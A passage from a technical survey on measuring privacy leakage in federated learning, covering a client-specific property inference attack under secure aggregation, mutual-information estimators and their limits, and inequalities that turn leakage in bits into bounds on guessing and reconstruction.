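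Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, turned this weakness into an attack that finds out which participants hold a particular record. The server follows the protocol throughout. It knows who took part in each round, as it normally would, and has some data similar to the participants'. The attack has four steps:

1. For each round, the server computes updates from its own data with and without the record, and fits a linear score that separates the two kinds.
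2. It applies the score to the sum of the participants' updates. Because the score is linear, the result is the sum of their individual scores.
3. Each round gives an equation with a different group of participants. The server uses regression to estimate everyone's average score.
4. It then finds the most likely set of holders, giving more weight to rounds in which the score separated the two kinds of update well.

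Suppose a participant with the record scores about 1 and one without it scores about 0. If A and B together score 1.1, B and C score 0.1, and A and C score 0.9, then the individual scores are 0.95 for A, 0.15 for B and −0.05 for C, so the record almost certainly belongs to A.

In the experiments, ten of 50 participants took part in each of 300 rounds, and five of the 50 held the record. The attack reached an F1 score of up to 86%, where 100% means no mistakes. F1 combines the share of accusations that are correct with the share of holders found. The attack needed about 100 rounds to become accurate, twice the number of participants. Accuracy fell when more participants joined. It also fell when participants had more data, because one record then affects an update less.

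Kerkouche and colleagues used only one number from each summed update, so a low average leakage per coordinate gives little protection against this kind of attack. Keeping the same group in every round would stop the attack, because all the equations would contain the same unknown total. The server could still learn that someone in the group holds the record, but not who.

### Bounds for other designs

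The 2026 protocols *ERIS* and *FedAttr*, mentioned earlier, come with similar bounds, which also contain constants whose values are unknown for real models:

| Work | Leakage per round, at most | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Elkordy and colleagues | (d*/2) ln(N/(N − 1)) + C₀d*/((N − 1)B) | C₀, and usually d* |
| *FedAttr* | (d*/2) ln(1 + 1/m) + C_ξ d*/m, where m measures the masking by other participants | C_ξ, and usually d* |
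| *ERIS* | npC/A, for n weights and A aggregators, if participants send a fraction p of the weights | C, except in a simplified Gaussian model |

The number of participants doesn't appear in the *ERIS* bound. Each aggregator sees its part of every individual update, so the other participants' updates don't help hide it. Participants could run secure aggregation separately for each part, but that adds the cryptographic overhead that the design was meant to avoid.

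Without a better value for C, the bound is too loose to be useful. For 32-bit numbers, the only value of C certain to hold is 32 bits. For one of the tested models, which has 62,000 weights, the bound with 50 aggregators and no compression is then about 40,000 bits per round, the estimated entropy of 70 MNIST images. The participants in the experiments had between 4 and 128 images, so for most of them the bound does not rule out complete disclosure after a single round.

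Attacks on *ERIS* give a better idea of the protection. Splitting a language model's updates among ten aggregators reduced the accuracy of membership inference from 98% to 71%, where guessing would give 50%. On CIFAR-10, 50 aggregators reduced it only from 68% to 63%. The bound fell by a factor of 50, but the attacker's advantage over guessing fell by less than a third, partly because the trained model itself reveals membership. An attacker who saw only the final model was right 59% of the time on CIFAR-10, and splitting the updates cannot prevent that.

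*FedAttr* is meant to identify which participants fine-tuned a language model on watermarked documents without permission, even though secure aggregation hides their individual updates. For each participant, the server requests sums of updates over random groups, several that include the participant and several that don't. It subtracts the average of the sums without the participant from the average of those with the participant. The other participants' updates cancel on average, which leaves a noisy estimate of the participant's update. The owner of the documents then tests this estimate for the watermark.

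The quantity m in the *FedAttr* bound is the number of other participants whose combined variation would mask the target as well as the protocol does. By default, there are ten participants, and the server requests five sums of each kind, each including five random others. These settings guarantee only m = 0.44. The first term of the bound is then 0.85 bits per coordinate, compared with 0.076 bits for an ordinary sum of ten updates. Including five others in each sum is already the best choice for these settings.

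After five rounds, *FedAttr* had identified all the participants who used watermarked documents, with no false positives. Whether a participant used them is a single bit of information about its private data, so the bound on mutual information did not hide it. *FedAttr* was meant to reveal this bit, but a server could use the same method to look for other properties of the data.

The bound covers only the estimate that the server passes on to the owner of the documents. The server receives 100 partial sums in each round, all computed from the same ten updates, and it knows which updates are in each sum. By combining the sums, it can almost always solve for every individual update exactly, even though secure aggregation protects each sum considered separately.

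## Estimating leakage from samples

The constants in these bounds are unknown for real models, so researchers often simulate a protocol many times and estimate the leakage from the results. Liu, Zhu and colleagues proposed such an estimate in *A Quantitative Metric for Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning* (2021) so that participants could judge the risk in their own gradients. They found that the risk depends on the model's state and the data distribution, so an estimate made early in training may not hold later.

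### Real pairs and shuffled pairs

Every method starts from the same kind of simulation:

1. Draw a secret s from the prior, for example a new dataset for one hospital.
2. Run the protocol with fresh data and randomness for everyone else, and record the adversary's view v.
3. Repeat until there are N pairs of a secret and a view.
4. Make shuffled pairs by matching each secret with the view from another run.

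In a shuffled pair, the view has nothing to do with the secret. Mutual information measures how much the real pairs differ from the shuffled ones:

I(S;V) = E[log p(s,v) / (p(s) p(v))],

where the average is over real pairs. The ratio is the frequency of a combination among real pairs divided by its frequency among shuffled pairs. In the two-bit example, a private bit of 0 together with a sum of 0 makes up a quarter of the real pairs and an eighth of the shuffled ones, so the ratio is 2.

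The first step is easy to get wrong. If the hospital keeps the same dataset in every run and draws only a new batch, as in the tests by Elkordy and colleagues, the estimate measures only how much the messages reveal about which batch was drawn.

### Nearest neighbours

The standard method for low-dimensional data comes from Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*. It involves no training. For each run, the analyst

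1. measures how far away every other run is, taking the larger of the distance between the secrets and the distance between the views;
2. notes the distance to the k-th nearest run, where k is a small number such as 1 or 3;
3. counts the runs whose secrets are closer than that (n_s) and the runs whose views are closer than that (n_v).

The estimate in nats is

ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_s + 1) + ψ(n_v + 1)],

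where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. With N = 1,000 and k = 1, a run with n_s = 5 and n_v = 3 contributes 3.4 nats, or 4.9 bits. If views reveal a lot about secrets, runs with similar views also have similar secrets. The nearest run is then very close, the counts are small and the estimate is high.

Kraskov and colleagues avoided estimating the entropies of the secret, the view and the pair separately, because the three estimates would use different distances and their errors would not cancel when combined. In simulations, their own method had no systematic error when the two variables were independent. They conjectured that this was true in general but could not prove it. *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators* (Gao, Oh and Viswanath, 2016) later proved that the method's estimate converges to the true value as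 N grows.

Li, Yu and colleagues used a non-parametric toolbox and 5,000 simulations to check how leakage falls as an honest group grows. Leakage is easy to estimate in this case because the secret and the sum are single numbers. A gradient has thousands of dimensions, and traditional estimators like these often fail beyond about ten.

The estimate also cannot exceed ψ(N) − ψ(k + 1), because the k − 1 nearest runs count towards both n_s and n_v, and the k-th counts towards one of them. With 1,000 runs and k = 1, this limit is 9.4 bits, even if the view contains the whole dataset.

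### Training a network to tell the pairs apart

MINE, which Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, introduced for high-dimensional data, trains a neural network to give each pair a score T(s,v). Training maximises

average of T over real pairs − ln(average of e^T over shuffled pairs).

If both averages were exact, this value could never exceed the mutual information, and the two would be equal when T is the logarithm of the ratio above (plus any constant). In the two-bit example, the best possible network gives the correct half bit. A network that has learned what a sum of 0 implies, but not what a sum of 2 implies, gives a quarter of a bit, and one that has learned nothing gives zero.

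Belghazi and colleagues found that MINE and the nearest-neighbour method both gave estimates of mutual information almost indistinguishable from the true values on two-dimensional data. MINE's estimates were clearly better for two 20-dimensional Gaussian variables.

In practice both averages come from a limited number of runs, so the estimate is no longer a lower bound and can fall above or below the true value, as Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) show in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*. A large network can memorise which secrets and views belong together and score those pairs high and the shuffled pairs low, with no limit on how high the estimate can go. The MINE estimates discussed in the previous section were up to 23 times what the choice of batch allowed, although *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* describes overestimates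 by MINE as unlikely.

An analyst can avoid this by training the network on some runs and evaluating it on new ones with a looser formula by Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, which replaces the logarithm of the second average with the average of e^(T−1). For a fixed network, the average result on new runs is at most the true leakage, though results can vary a lot between sets of runs.

Contrastive estimators such as InfoNCE vary less. They take K runs and ask the network to match each view with the secret that produced it. The estimate is the average over the K runs of

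log [ e^T(sᵢ,vᵢ) / ((1/K) Σⱼ e^T(sⱼ,vᵢ)) ].

Poole and colleagues prove that the contrastive estimate is, on average, a lower bound on mutual information. The score of the correct secret also appears in the denominator, so the estimate can't exceed log K, where K is the number of runs. With 1,000 runs, the limit is about 10 bits. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) revises the contrastive objective. With very many runs, the revised estimate behaves like a bound between MINE's and the looser one.

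### Upper bounds and CLUB

A participant who wants assurance needs an upper bound on the leakage. Poole and colleagues describe one for cases where the analyst knows p(v|s), the distribution of the view for each possible secret. The analyst knows it, for example, when the secret is a participant's update and the participant adds Gaussian noise of known variance to it. The analyst chooses any distribution q(v) and averages log [p(v|s)/q(v)] over real pairs of secret and view. On average the result is at least as large as the leakage, and a poor choice of q only makes it larger.

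Some choices of q require no simulation. Suppose a participant shortens every update to a length of at most C and adds independent Gaussian noise of variance σ² to each coordinate. If q is the distribution of the noise alone, the bound is C²/(2σ²) nats. With C = σ, the leakage is at most 0.72 bits, regardless of the number of coordinates or the distribution of the data.

CLUB, from Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020), in *CLUB*, uses shuffled pairs instead of q:

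average of log p(v|s) over real pairs − average of log p(v|s) over shuffled pairs.

CLUB is also an upper bound if p(v|s) is known, but it can be loose. For a Gaussian secret S with Gaussian noise R, it equals var S / var R nats. It gives 0.21 bits when the true leakage is 0.1 bits, and 1.44 bits when the true leakage is 0.5 bits.

With secure aggregation, the other participants' updates act as the noise, and nobody knows their distribution. The analyst then has to train a network to approximate p(v|s), and CLUB is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound. Cheng and colleagues prove that it is still an upper bound if the network's distribution is closer to the real pairs than to the shuffled ones. Otherwise, its error is smaller than the network's approximation error. But the analyst can't check either condition without knowing p(v|s). If the network's output doesn't depend on the secret,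 the two averages are the same and CLUB gives zero, whatever the true leakage is.

| Method | What the analyst fits | Result compared with the true leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Nothing | Above or below |
| MINE | A score for each pair | Above or below; below if the averages were exact |
| Contrastive | A score for each pair | Below on average, and never above log K |
| CLUB, known p(v\|s) | Nothing | Above on average |
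| CLUB, learned p(v\|s) | A model of the view given the secret | Above or below |

### What a limited number of runs can prove

A lower bound on leakage can show that a protocol is unsafe, but not that it is private. A lower bound of 0.1 bits is consistent with a true leakage of 0.1 bits or 1,000 bits. A small network, too few runs or training that stopped early can all reduce the estimate, which makes the protocol look safer.

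Lower bounds can't show large leakage either. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, consider any method that turns N runs into a lower bound and is correct with 99% confidence for every possible distribution. They prove that, for N of at least 50, such a method gives at most

2 ln N + 5 nats

at least 96% of the time. For 1,000 runs, this is 27 bits. In a related theorem for relative entropy, which measures how far apart two distributions are, the limit is ln N, or 10 bits for 1,000 samples.

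The proof relies on the fact that a small sample rarely contains repeats. Suppose an analyst draws 1,000 datasets and they are all different. They may come from 2⁵⁶⁷ equally likely possibilities, which is 567 bits of entropy. But 1,000 draws from only 68 million equally likely possibilities would also all be different more than 99% of the time, and the entropy would then be 26 bits. A method that must be right in the second case can't give an estimate above 26 bits in the first.

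This affects the image entropies of 567 and 1,403 bits used as denominators in published leakage percentages. The 60,000 training images in MNIST could support a guaranteed lower bound of about 39 bits. Certifying 567 bits would take more than 10¹⁷⁰ samples, by the formula in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*. The published entropies may be roughly right, but they depend on assumptions about what images look like, and overestimating them would make the leakage percentages too low.

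Belghazi and colleagues had published a theorem that MINE needs far fewer samples, but McAllester and Stratos found an error in its proof. The required number actually grows exponentially with the largest score the network can give. *Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) cites a later error bound for networks with a single hidden layer, which applies only to sufficiently regular distributions with bounded values. Part of that error grows as d^(3/2)/√n for d dimensions and n samples, so keeping that part the same size with ten times as many dimensions requires about a thousand times as many samples.

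Samples alone can give an upper limit on leakage if the secret and the view have only a few possible values. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives a formula by which about 380,000 runs are enough to measure the half bit of leakage in the two-bit example to within 0.1 bits with 95% confidence. If the secret and the view could each take 1,024 values, the same formula gives about 190 billion runs.

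For larger secrets, a simulation can easily miss rare disclosures. For example, a protocol might reveal 1,000 independent yes-or-no diagnoses in one round out of 10,000 and nothing in the others. If yes and no are equally likely, the average leakage is 0.1 bits per round. A simulation of 1,000 rounds has a 90% chance of containing no disclosure, in which case the analyst would see no leakage.

### How estimators perform on high-dimensional data

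Benchmarks test estimators on data for which the true mutual information is known. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, paired images so that they shared only their class or had related brightness levels. They found no method that was best everywhere. Some of their errors, in nats, were:

| Data | True value | Nearest neighbours | MINE | Diffusion |
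|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST images, related brightness | 1 | Too slow | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| MNIST images, related brightness | 3 | Too slow | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| MNIST images, related brightness | 5 | Too slow | 2.30 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10, compressed to 16 numbers, same class | 2.3 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, compressed to 512 numbers, same class | 2.3 | Too slow | 0.02 | Unstable |

The diffusion estimator trains a network to remove noise from one variable, with and without access to the other, and calculates the mutual information from the difference. It is not subject to the logarithmic limit because its estimate isn't a guaranteed lower bound. With 64-dimensional variables and a true value of 128 nats, it recovered about 100 nats for Gaussian data but only 50 for uniformly distributed data with the same dependency. It also tended to overestimate when samples were scarce.

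On uncompressed CIFAR-10 images, MINE and the contrastive estimators failed completely, but they were nearly perfect after another network had compressed the images. The paired images had only their class in common, and that network had learned to recognise classes. An analyst who compresses gradients needs to know in advance which features leak information, or the estimate may miss leakage through features that the compression discards.

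Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, explain when neural estimators work. They generated pairs of 500-dimensional variables that shared 4 bits of information and varied the number of hidden factors that carried it:

- With 10 factors, 256 samples were enough for an accurate estimate.
- With 100 factors, the estimators recovered only part of the information, even from about 100,000 samples.
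- With 500 factors, each carrying 0.008 bits, the estimate stayed far too low.

Secure aggregation resembles the last case. With 100 participants and Gaussian updates, the sum leaks 0.0072 bits in each coordinate. Abdelaleem and colleagues find that the number of samples must grow as K²/I, where K is the number of factors and I is the information in nats. For the linear MNIST model with 20 participants, where the Gaussian formula gives 261 bits over 7,065 coordinates, this scaling suggests that detecting the leakage would take a few hundred thousand simulated rounds. A low estimate from a few thousand rounds would therefore be weak evidence that the protocol leaks little.

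### Checks on an estimate

An estimator should give zero when the analyst replaces the real pairs with shuffled ones. One version of the diffusion estimator failed this check on the compressed CIFAR-10 images, where it was off by 4 nats. Passing the check proves little, because an estimator that has learned nothing also gives zero.

**Known Gaussian cases.** The analyst can test an estimator by replacing the updates with Gaussian ones that have the same covariance, running it on the same number of samples, and comparing its estimate with the leakage given by the formula for sums. In the 261-bit example, a contrastive estimator with 1,000 runs would fail because it can't return more than 10 bits. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, as the diffusion estimator's results for uniform data show.

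Abdelaleem and colleagues split the data into two equal parts, then three, and so on up to ten, and estimate mutual information on each part. If the estimates fall on a straight line when plotted against the number of parts, they extend the line to estimate what unlimited data would give. If the line bends, they recommend reporting that the estimation failed. On noisy MNIST images that shared only the digit, the method gave 3.13 ± 0.12 bits, compared with a true value of 3.3.

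The analyst should enlarge the network until the estimate stops rising. Even then, the estimate can be wrong if the type of network is unsuitable.

With batches of 128 pairs, InfoNCE levelled off at 7 bits when the true value was 8. SMILE, a version of MINE that limits extreme scores, gave far too high a value on large samples. A large gap between the two estimates may mean that the mutual information is high or that the estimates are unstable.

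No leakage estimate should exceed the entropy of the secret. Numerical precision also limits estimates. For example, two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.999999 share 9.5 bits of mutual information. An error of one millionth in the correlation, about the precision of a 32-bit number, changes that figure substantially.

The procedure by Abdelaleem and colleagues never overestimated the true value by much, and they regard modest underestimates as a minor concern because these shrink with more data. That makes sense in neuroscience, where a false discovery is the main danger, but in a privacy assessment an underestimate is the more dangerous error. They also pick the point in training where the score on held-out data peaks but report the score on the training data at that point, so the result isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound.

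### Distance correlation and the Hilbert-Schmidt criterion

Some researchers use dependency measures that are easier to calculate and need no trained network. One is the distance correlation. The analyst lists the distances between all pairs of secrets and between the corresponding pairs of views, centres both lists, and calculates how strongly they are correlated. The result lies between 0 and 1 and, for variables with finite means, is 0 only if they are independent. In the earlier example where X is −1, 0 or 1 and Y = X², the ordinary correlation is 0, but the distance correlation is 0.56.

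In *NoPeek*, Vepakomma, Singh and colleagues (2020) applied distance correlation to split learning, a form of joint training in which a participant runs the first layers of a network on its own data and sends the result to a server, which runs the remaining layers. They added the distance correlation between the raw data and the transmitted values to the training loss, so that training reduced both this correlation and the prediction error. Images reconstructed from the transmitted values became much worse, while the classifier remained accurate.

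A message can disclose private data completely even when its distance correlation with that data is near zero. Suppose a hospital sends a server two numbers, a random one with a standard deviation of 1,000 and a patient's blood pressure divided by 1,000. The random number determines almost all of the distance between two messages, so the distance correlation with the blood pressure is close to zero. But the server can recover the exact blood pressure by multiplying the second number by 1,000.

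Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2021), in *Unleashing the Tiger*, attacked split learning with a malicious server that sends back false gradients. These train the participant's layers to produce outputs that the server can invert, and NoPeek's distance-correlation penalty did not prevent the reconstruction. This doesn't contradict NoPeek's results for a semi-honest server, because NoPeek was not designed for a server that breaks the protocol.

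The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion replaces distances with similarity scores, called kernels. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−distance²/(2w²)), where the analyst chooses the width w. For each pair of samples, the criterion multiplies the centred similarity between the secrets by the centred similarity between the views, then averages these products. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only when the variables are independent. With a linear kernel, it detects only ordinary correlation, so it would miss the dependency between X and X². The Gaussian version also fails on the blood pressure example if the analyst sets the width to suit the large random number.

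Peng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Bilateral Dependency Optimization*, used the criterion to train classifiers whose hidden layers depend less on the input image. They reported that attacks which reconstruct faces from a trained classifier became less successful. This result applies to trained models, so attacks on exchanged gradients would need a separate test.

Neither measure can be converted into bits, so neither gives a bound on how well an attacker can guess. Their values also depend on the sample. In high dimensions, the usual estimate of distance correlation from a small batch can be close to 1 even when the data are independent. An analyst should therefore compare the estimate with its value for shuffled pairs.

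### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, leave out information that no realistic attacker could extract. They restrict the adversary to a chosen class F of prediction methods, for example networks of a certain size. The usable information is

H_F(S) − H_F(S|V),

where H_F(S|V) is the lowest average logarithmic loss that any method in F achieves when it predicts the secret from the view, and H_F(S) is the lowest without the view. To estimate it, the analyst trains one predictor with the view and one without, then compares their losses on new runs. With no restriction on F, the result is the mutual information. McAllester and Stratos proposed the same subtraction as an estimate of mutual information, without any guarantee that it lies above or below the truth.

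Processing can increase usable information but not mutual information. For example, decrypting a message makes its content available to methods that couldn't break the cipher. Low usable information therefore doesn't rule out leakage to an attacker who first transforms the view in a way that F does not include.

In the readmission model, the usable information can be zero even though an attacker can recover the whole record by dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient. Let F contain only linear predictors with a squared-error loss, and suppose the model predicts the true risk for every possible record x, so that a fraction p of the patients with exactly that record return. The prediction error p − ℓ then averages zero for every record, so the gradient is uncorrelated with x and linear predictors can't extract anything from it.

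Of the three substitutes, usable information is the most directly connected to reconstruction. If F consists of image-generating networks with a squared-error loss, the usable information is proportional to how much the view reduces the reconstruction error. A value of zero means no network in F does better than always guessing the average image. The measure doesn't cover the gradient-matching search by Geiping and colleagues or the equation-solving attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, unless networks in F can reproduce what those attacks do.

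## Converting bits into limits on guessing and reconstruction

Several inequalities convert a figure in bits into a limit on the average success of any attacker, even one with unlimited computing power. This conversion is needed because the figure doesn't directly give the probability that, for example, a server guesses a patient's diagnosis. The inequalities all rely on the data-processing inequality, which applies because the attacker computes its guess from its view.

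The calculation needs the exact leakage or an upper bound on it. If the leakage estimate is too low, the calculated limit on the attacker's success will also be too low.

### Guessing one of many secrets

Suppose the secret S has M possible values and the attacker's guess is wrong with probability P. Fano's inequality limits how small P can be. To derive it, imagine describing the secret to someone who holds the view V and can therefore work out the attacker's guess:

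1. Tell them whether the guess is right. This takes h(P) = −P log₂ P − (1 − P) log₂(1 − P) bits on average, which is never more than 1 bit.
2. If the guess is wrong, tell them which of the other M − 1 values is correct. This takes at most log₂(M − 1) bits, and it is necessary only with probability P.

The uncertainty that remains after seeing the view can't exceed the length of this description, so

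H(S|V) ≤ h(P) + P log₂(M − 1).

The left side equals H(S) − I(S;V). If all M values are equally likely, H(S) is log₂ M. Rounding h(P) up to 1 and M − 1 up to M then gives a simpler formula:

probability of success ≤ (I(S;V) + 1) / log₂ M.

With 2²⁰ (about a million) equally likely secrets and 1 bit of leakage, the limit is 2/20, so any guess fails at least 90% of the time. Solving the original inequality numerically, without rounding, lowers the highest possible success rate from 10% to 6.8%. The same calculation for other cases gives:

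| Equally likely secrets | Leakage | Success without the view | Highest possible success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.011 bits (0.0078 nats) | 50% | 56% |
| 2 | 0.5 bits | 50% | 89% |
| 100 | 1.44 bits (1 nat) | 1% | 36% |
| About a million | 1 bit | 0.0001% | 6.8% |
| About a million | 10 bits | 0.0001% | 55% |

One bit of leakage usually helps an attacker much less than the limit in the table would permit. A protocol that reveals only which half of a list of a million possible secrets contains the true one leaks 1 bit, and it raises the chance of guessing the secret from one in a million to two in a million. To reach 6.8% with the same leakage, a protocol would have to send the true secret 6.8% of the time and a random wrong one otherwise, without indicating which it sent.

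### Success before and after seeing the view

Xiao and Devadas (2022), in *PAC Privacy*, compare the attacker's probability of success p with p₀, the best that anyone could achieve without the view. They prove that

p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)) ≤ I(S;V),

with the leakage in nats. The left side is the relative entropy between two yes-or-no events with probabilities p and p₀.

The proof uses the fact that mutual information is the relative entropy between the real and shuffled pairs from the previous section. Suppose the attacker makes a guess for each pair and we record only whether it was right. The guess is right with probability p on real pairs and at most p₀ on shuffled pairs, where the view doesn't help. Reducing each pair to "right" or "wrong" is a form of processing, and processing can't increase relative entropy.

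Suppose a hospital shortens its update to a length of at most C and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8C to every coordinate. By the bound C²/(2σ²) from the previous section, one round leaks at most 1/128, or 0.0078, nats about anything in the hospital's data. If an attacker initially gives a patient a 50% chance of being in the data, it can then decide membership correctly at most 56% of the time. With fresh noise in every round, the leakage bounds add up, and the limit on the attacker's success rises to about 70% after ten rounds. After 89 rounds, the total exceeds the 0.69 nats in a yes-or-no secret with even odds, so the bound no longer limits the attacker's success.

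Pinsker's inequality gives a quicker but weaker limit, under which the success rate can rise by at most √(I/2), with I in nats. For 0.0078 nats this is 6.2 percentage points, almost the same as the full formula gives. For 100 equally likely secrets and 1 nat, however, it allows a success rate of 72%, compared with 36% from the full formula.

The relative-entropy bound and Fano's inequality are algebraically the same if all secrets are equally likely, but can differ otherwise. Suppose only 1% of an attacker's targets are in the hospital's data, so that always answering "not a member" is right 99% of the time. With 0.0078 nats of leakage, the attacker's accuracy is at most 99.94% by the relative-entropy bound and at most 99.17% by Fano's inequality. For other priors the relative-entropy bound is tighter, so an analyst can calculate both and use the lower.

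The relative-entropy bound lets the analyst choose what counts as success. For the blood pressures with a standard deviation of 20 mmHg, success might mean a guess within 5 mmHg. Without any message, guessing the mean succeeds 20% of the time. A leakage of 0.1 bits raises the upper limit on the success rate to 36%. If Gaussian noise keeps the leakage to this amount, the best attacker succeeds only 21% of the time.

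The starting probability p₀ must reflect everything the attacker knows. An attacker who has already narrowed a million possible secrets down to two may need only one more bit. In such cases, Xiao and Devadas replace the leakage with the mutual information conditional on the attacker's knowledge. This conditional value can be larger than the original, as in the earlier example with 300 other participants.

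A small leakage about a whole dataset can also give a much stricter limit for each record. Xiao and Devadas consider a dataset of independent records, each equally likely to be any of 100 values, and a procedure that treats all records alike. They show that if the output leaks 1 nat about the dataset, an attacker can identify a given record with probability at most 17% when there are ten records and 6% when there are 50. The chain rule gives even lower limits. The leakages about independent records add up to at most 1 nat, so each record leaks at most 0.1 nats when there are ten and 0.02 nats when there are 50. The relative-entropy bound then limits the probability of identification to 8% and 3.6%, respectively. These limits don't apply to an attacker who already knows the other records.

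### Tests against real guessing attacks

*Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi, 2022) compares Fano's inequality with attacks in three settings. It measures the attacker's advantage, which is 0 if the attacker does only as well as the best guess without the view and 1 if the attacker is certain to succeed.

**Synthetic secrets.** The secret was one of ten equally likely values, and the protocol either sometimes replaced it with a random value or added Gaussian noise. Because the leakage could be calculated or closely approximated, the limit on guessing nearly matched the best possible attacker's success rate over 100,000 trials.

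A linear model predicted patients' doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, from their records. The strongest attackers knew everything in the data except which of three variants of a gene one patient had. With a noise level of 0.1 on the model's weights, the limit on the advantage was about 0.1. The most common variant occurs in 37% of patients, so an attacker could guess the variant correctly at most 43% of the time. All three attacks stayed below the limit, and the noise made the dose predictions only moderately worse.

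Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 with added noise on a sentence whose secret ending was one of 50,256 possible words or word fragments. The attacker guessed the ending whose probability had risen most, and its success rate stayed well below the limit. The researchers suspect that their bound on the leakage was too loose in this case, but a weak attack would produce the same gap.

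They conclude that participants can tolerate more leakage when the secret has more possible values, because the limit depends on leakage relative to log M. Their example equates a leakage bound of 1 nat for membership with one of 23 nats for a secret with 10¹⁰ possible values. Fano's inequality allows certain success in both cases, because 1 nat is more than the 0.69 nats in a membership bit and 23 nats is the entire entropy of the larger secret. A leakage of 2.3 nats about the larger secret would be a better example, since it caps success at about 13%.

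### Limits on reconstruction error

An attacker will almost never guess a continuous record exactly, so the usual measure is the mean squared error D of its reconstruction Ŝ. Leakage limits D as follows:

1. The uncertainty that remains after seeing the view is h(S|V) = h(S) − I(S;V), where h is differential entropy.
2. The attacker computes Ŝ from the view, so subtracting it doesn't change this uncertainty. The error S − Ŝ must therefore have a differential entropy of at least h(S) − I(S;V).
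3. An error with mean square D has a differential entropy of at most ½ log₂(2πe D), the value for a Gaussian.

Combining these gives D ≥ 2^(2(h(S) − I)) / (2πe). For a Gaussian secret, this simplifies to the rate-distortion bound

D ≥ var S · 2^(−2I),

with I in bits. If a blood pressure reading leaks 0.1 bits, the attacker's typical error can fall from 20 mmHg to 18.7 mmHg at best. For n independent Gaussian values with equal variance, the exponent becomes −2I/n, and D is the average error per value.

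We can apply this to the 2,245 bits that an earlier section calculated as the reported limit for a batch of 32 small colour photographs. Each photograph consists of 3,072 values. If these were independent and Gaussian, the minimum error would be:

| Where the 2,245 bits go | Values they describe | Reduction in the minimum squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over all 32 images | 98,304 | 3% |
| Entirely to one image | 3,072 | 64% |

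The limit on the whole batch does not tell a participant which of these cases applies.

Real images are easier to reconstruct than independent pixels because neighbouring pixels resemble each other. If half the variance of every pixel comes from the overall brightness of the image, three bits about the brightness reduce the squared error by 49%. Three bits could reduce it by only 0.14% if all 3,072 pixels were independent. If the earlier estimate of 1,403 bits for the entropy of one of these photographs is right, 2,245 bits would be enough to describe one completely.

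### Limits for real images

Applying the general formula to real images requires their differential entropy, which is hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, estimate it from a sample, allowing for estimation error so that the resulting limit holds with 95% confidence. They consider training in which every step clips each record's gradient and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. The attacker sees the model after every step and knows all the other records. The leakage bound depends only on the amount of noise and how often training uses each record, so it can be computed before training starts.

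They report the attacker's root mean squared error as a fraction of the error from guessing the average image. With noise that gives differential privacy at ε = 8, this fraction was at least 0.68 to 0.75, depending on which of four image sets was used. On photographs of celebrity faces, it was at least 0.51 at ε = 16. A classifier reached 96% accuracy in that setting, one percentage point less than without noise.

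Bourne and Allison also ran an attack that used knowledge of what typical images look like. They made the attack as easy as possible by choosing a model whose gradient for a record is the record itself. The average error over 100 target images stayed above the limit. Some individual images had errors below the limit, which is possible because the limit applies only to the average.

Most of the measurable gap came from how the method handles high dimensions. It splits each image into blocks of at most 32 values and assumes that the full leakage could apply to every block. This keeps the limit valid but makes it looser. With a leakage of 2,245 bits, the exponent −2I/n would be about −140 even for the largest blocks, and the limit would be practically zero. The method is therefore useful only when the leakage about each record is small.

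*WARP* (2025) derives an entropy-based limit on how well an attacker can reconstruct data from gradients, assuming that gradient features follow a mixture of Gaussian distributions. If real gradients don't fit this model, an attacker may do better than the limit.

### Pixel error and recognisability

Pixel error is an unreliable measure of whether anyone could recognise a reconstructed image. Shifting a detailed photograph by a few pixels changes many pixel values but leaves the person in it just as recognisable. An average of many faces may have a smaller pixel error and look like nobody in particular. In a medical scan, the part that reveals a tumour may cover 1% of the pixels and hardly affect the total error.

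One response is to measure the error in a different representation. Bourne and Allison use LPIPS, which compares images by features computed by a trained image-recognition network and follows human judgements of similarity more closely than pixel error does. The leakage bound stays the same, and only the entropy must be re-estimated. For the faces at ε = 16, the limit on the error was 0.59 of the error from the best guess without the view, compared with 0.51 for pixels. These fractions have different baselines, so the larger one does not mean that the faces are harder to recognise than the pixel figure suggests. Neither fraction shows the error at which a person becomes recognisable.

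Xiao and Devadas prefer to ask whether an attacker can identify the right image among known candidates. The relative-entropy bound covers this directly.

### Fisher information leakage

Fisher information measures how much the probabilities of different views change when the secret changes slightly. For a single number s it is

F(s) = E[(∂ ln p(v|s) / ∂s)²],

where the average is over the views v that s can produce. According to the Cramér-Rao bound, any unbiased estimate of s has a variance of at least 1/F(s). An estimate is unbiased if, for every possible value of the secret, it is right on average.

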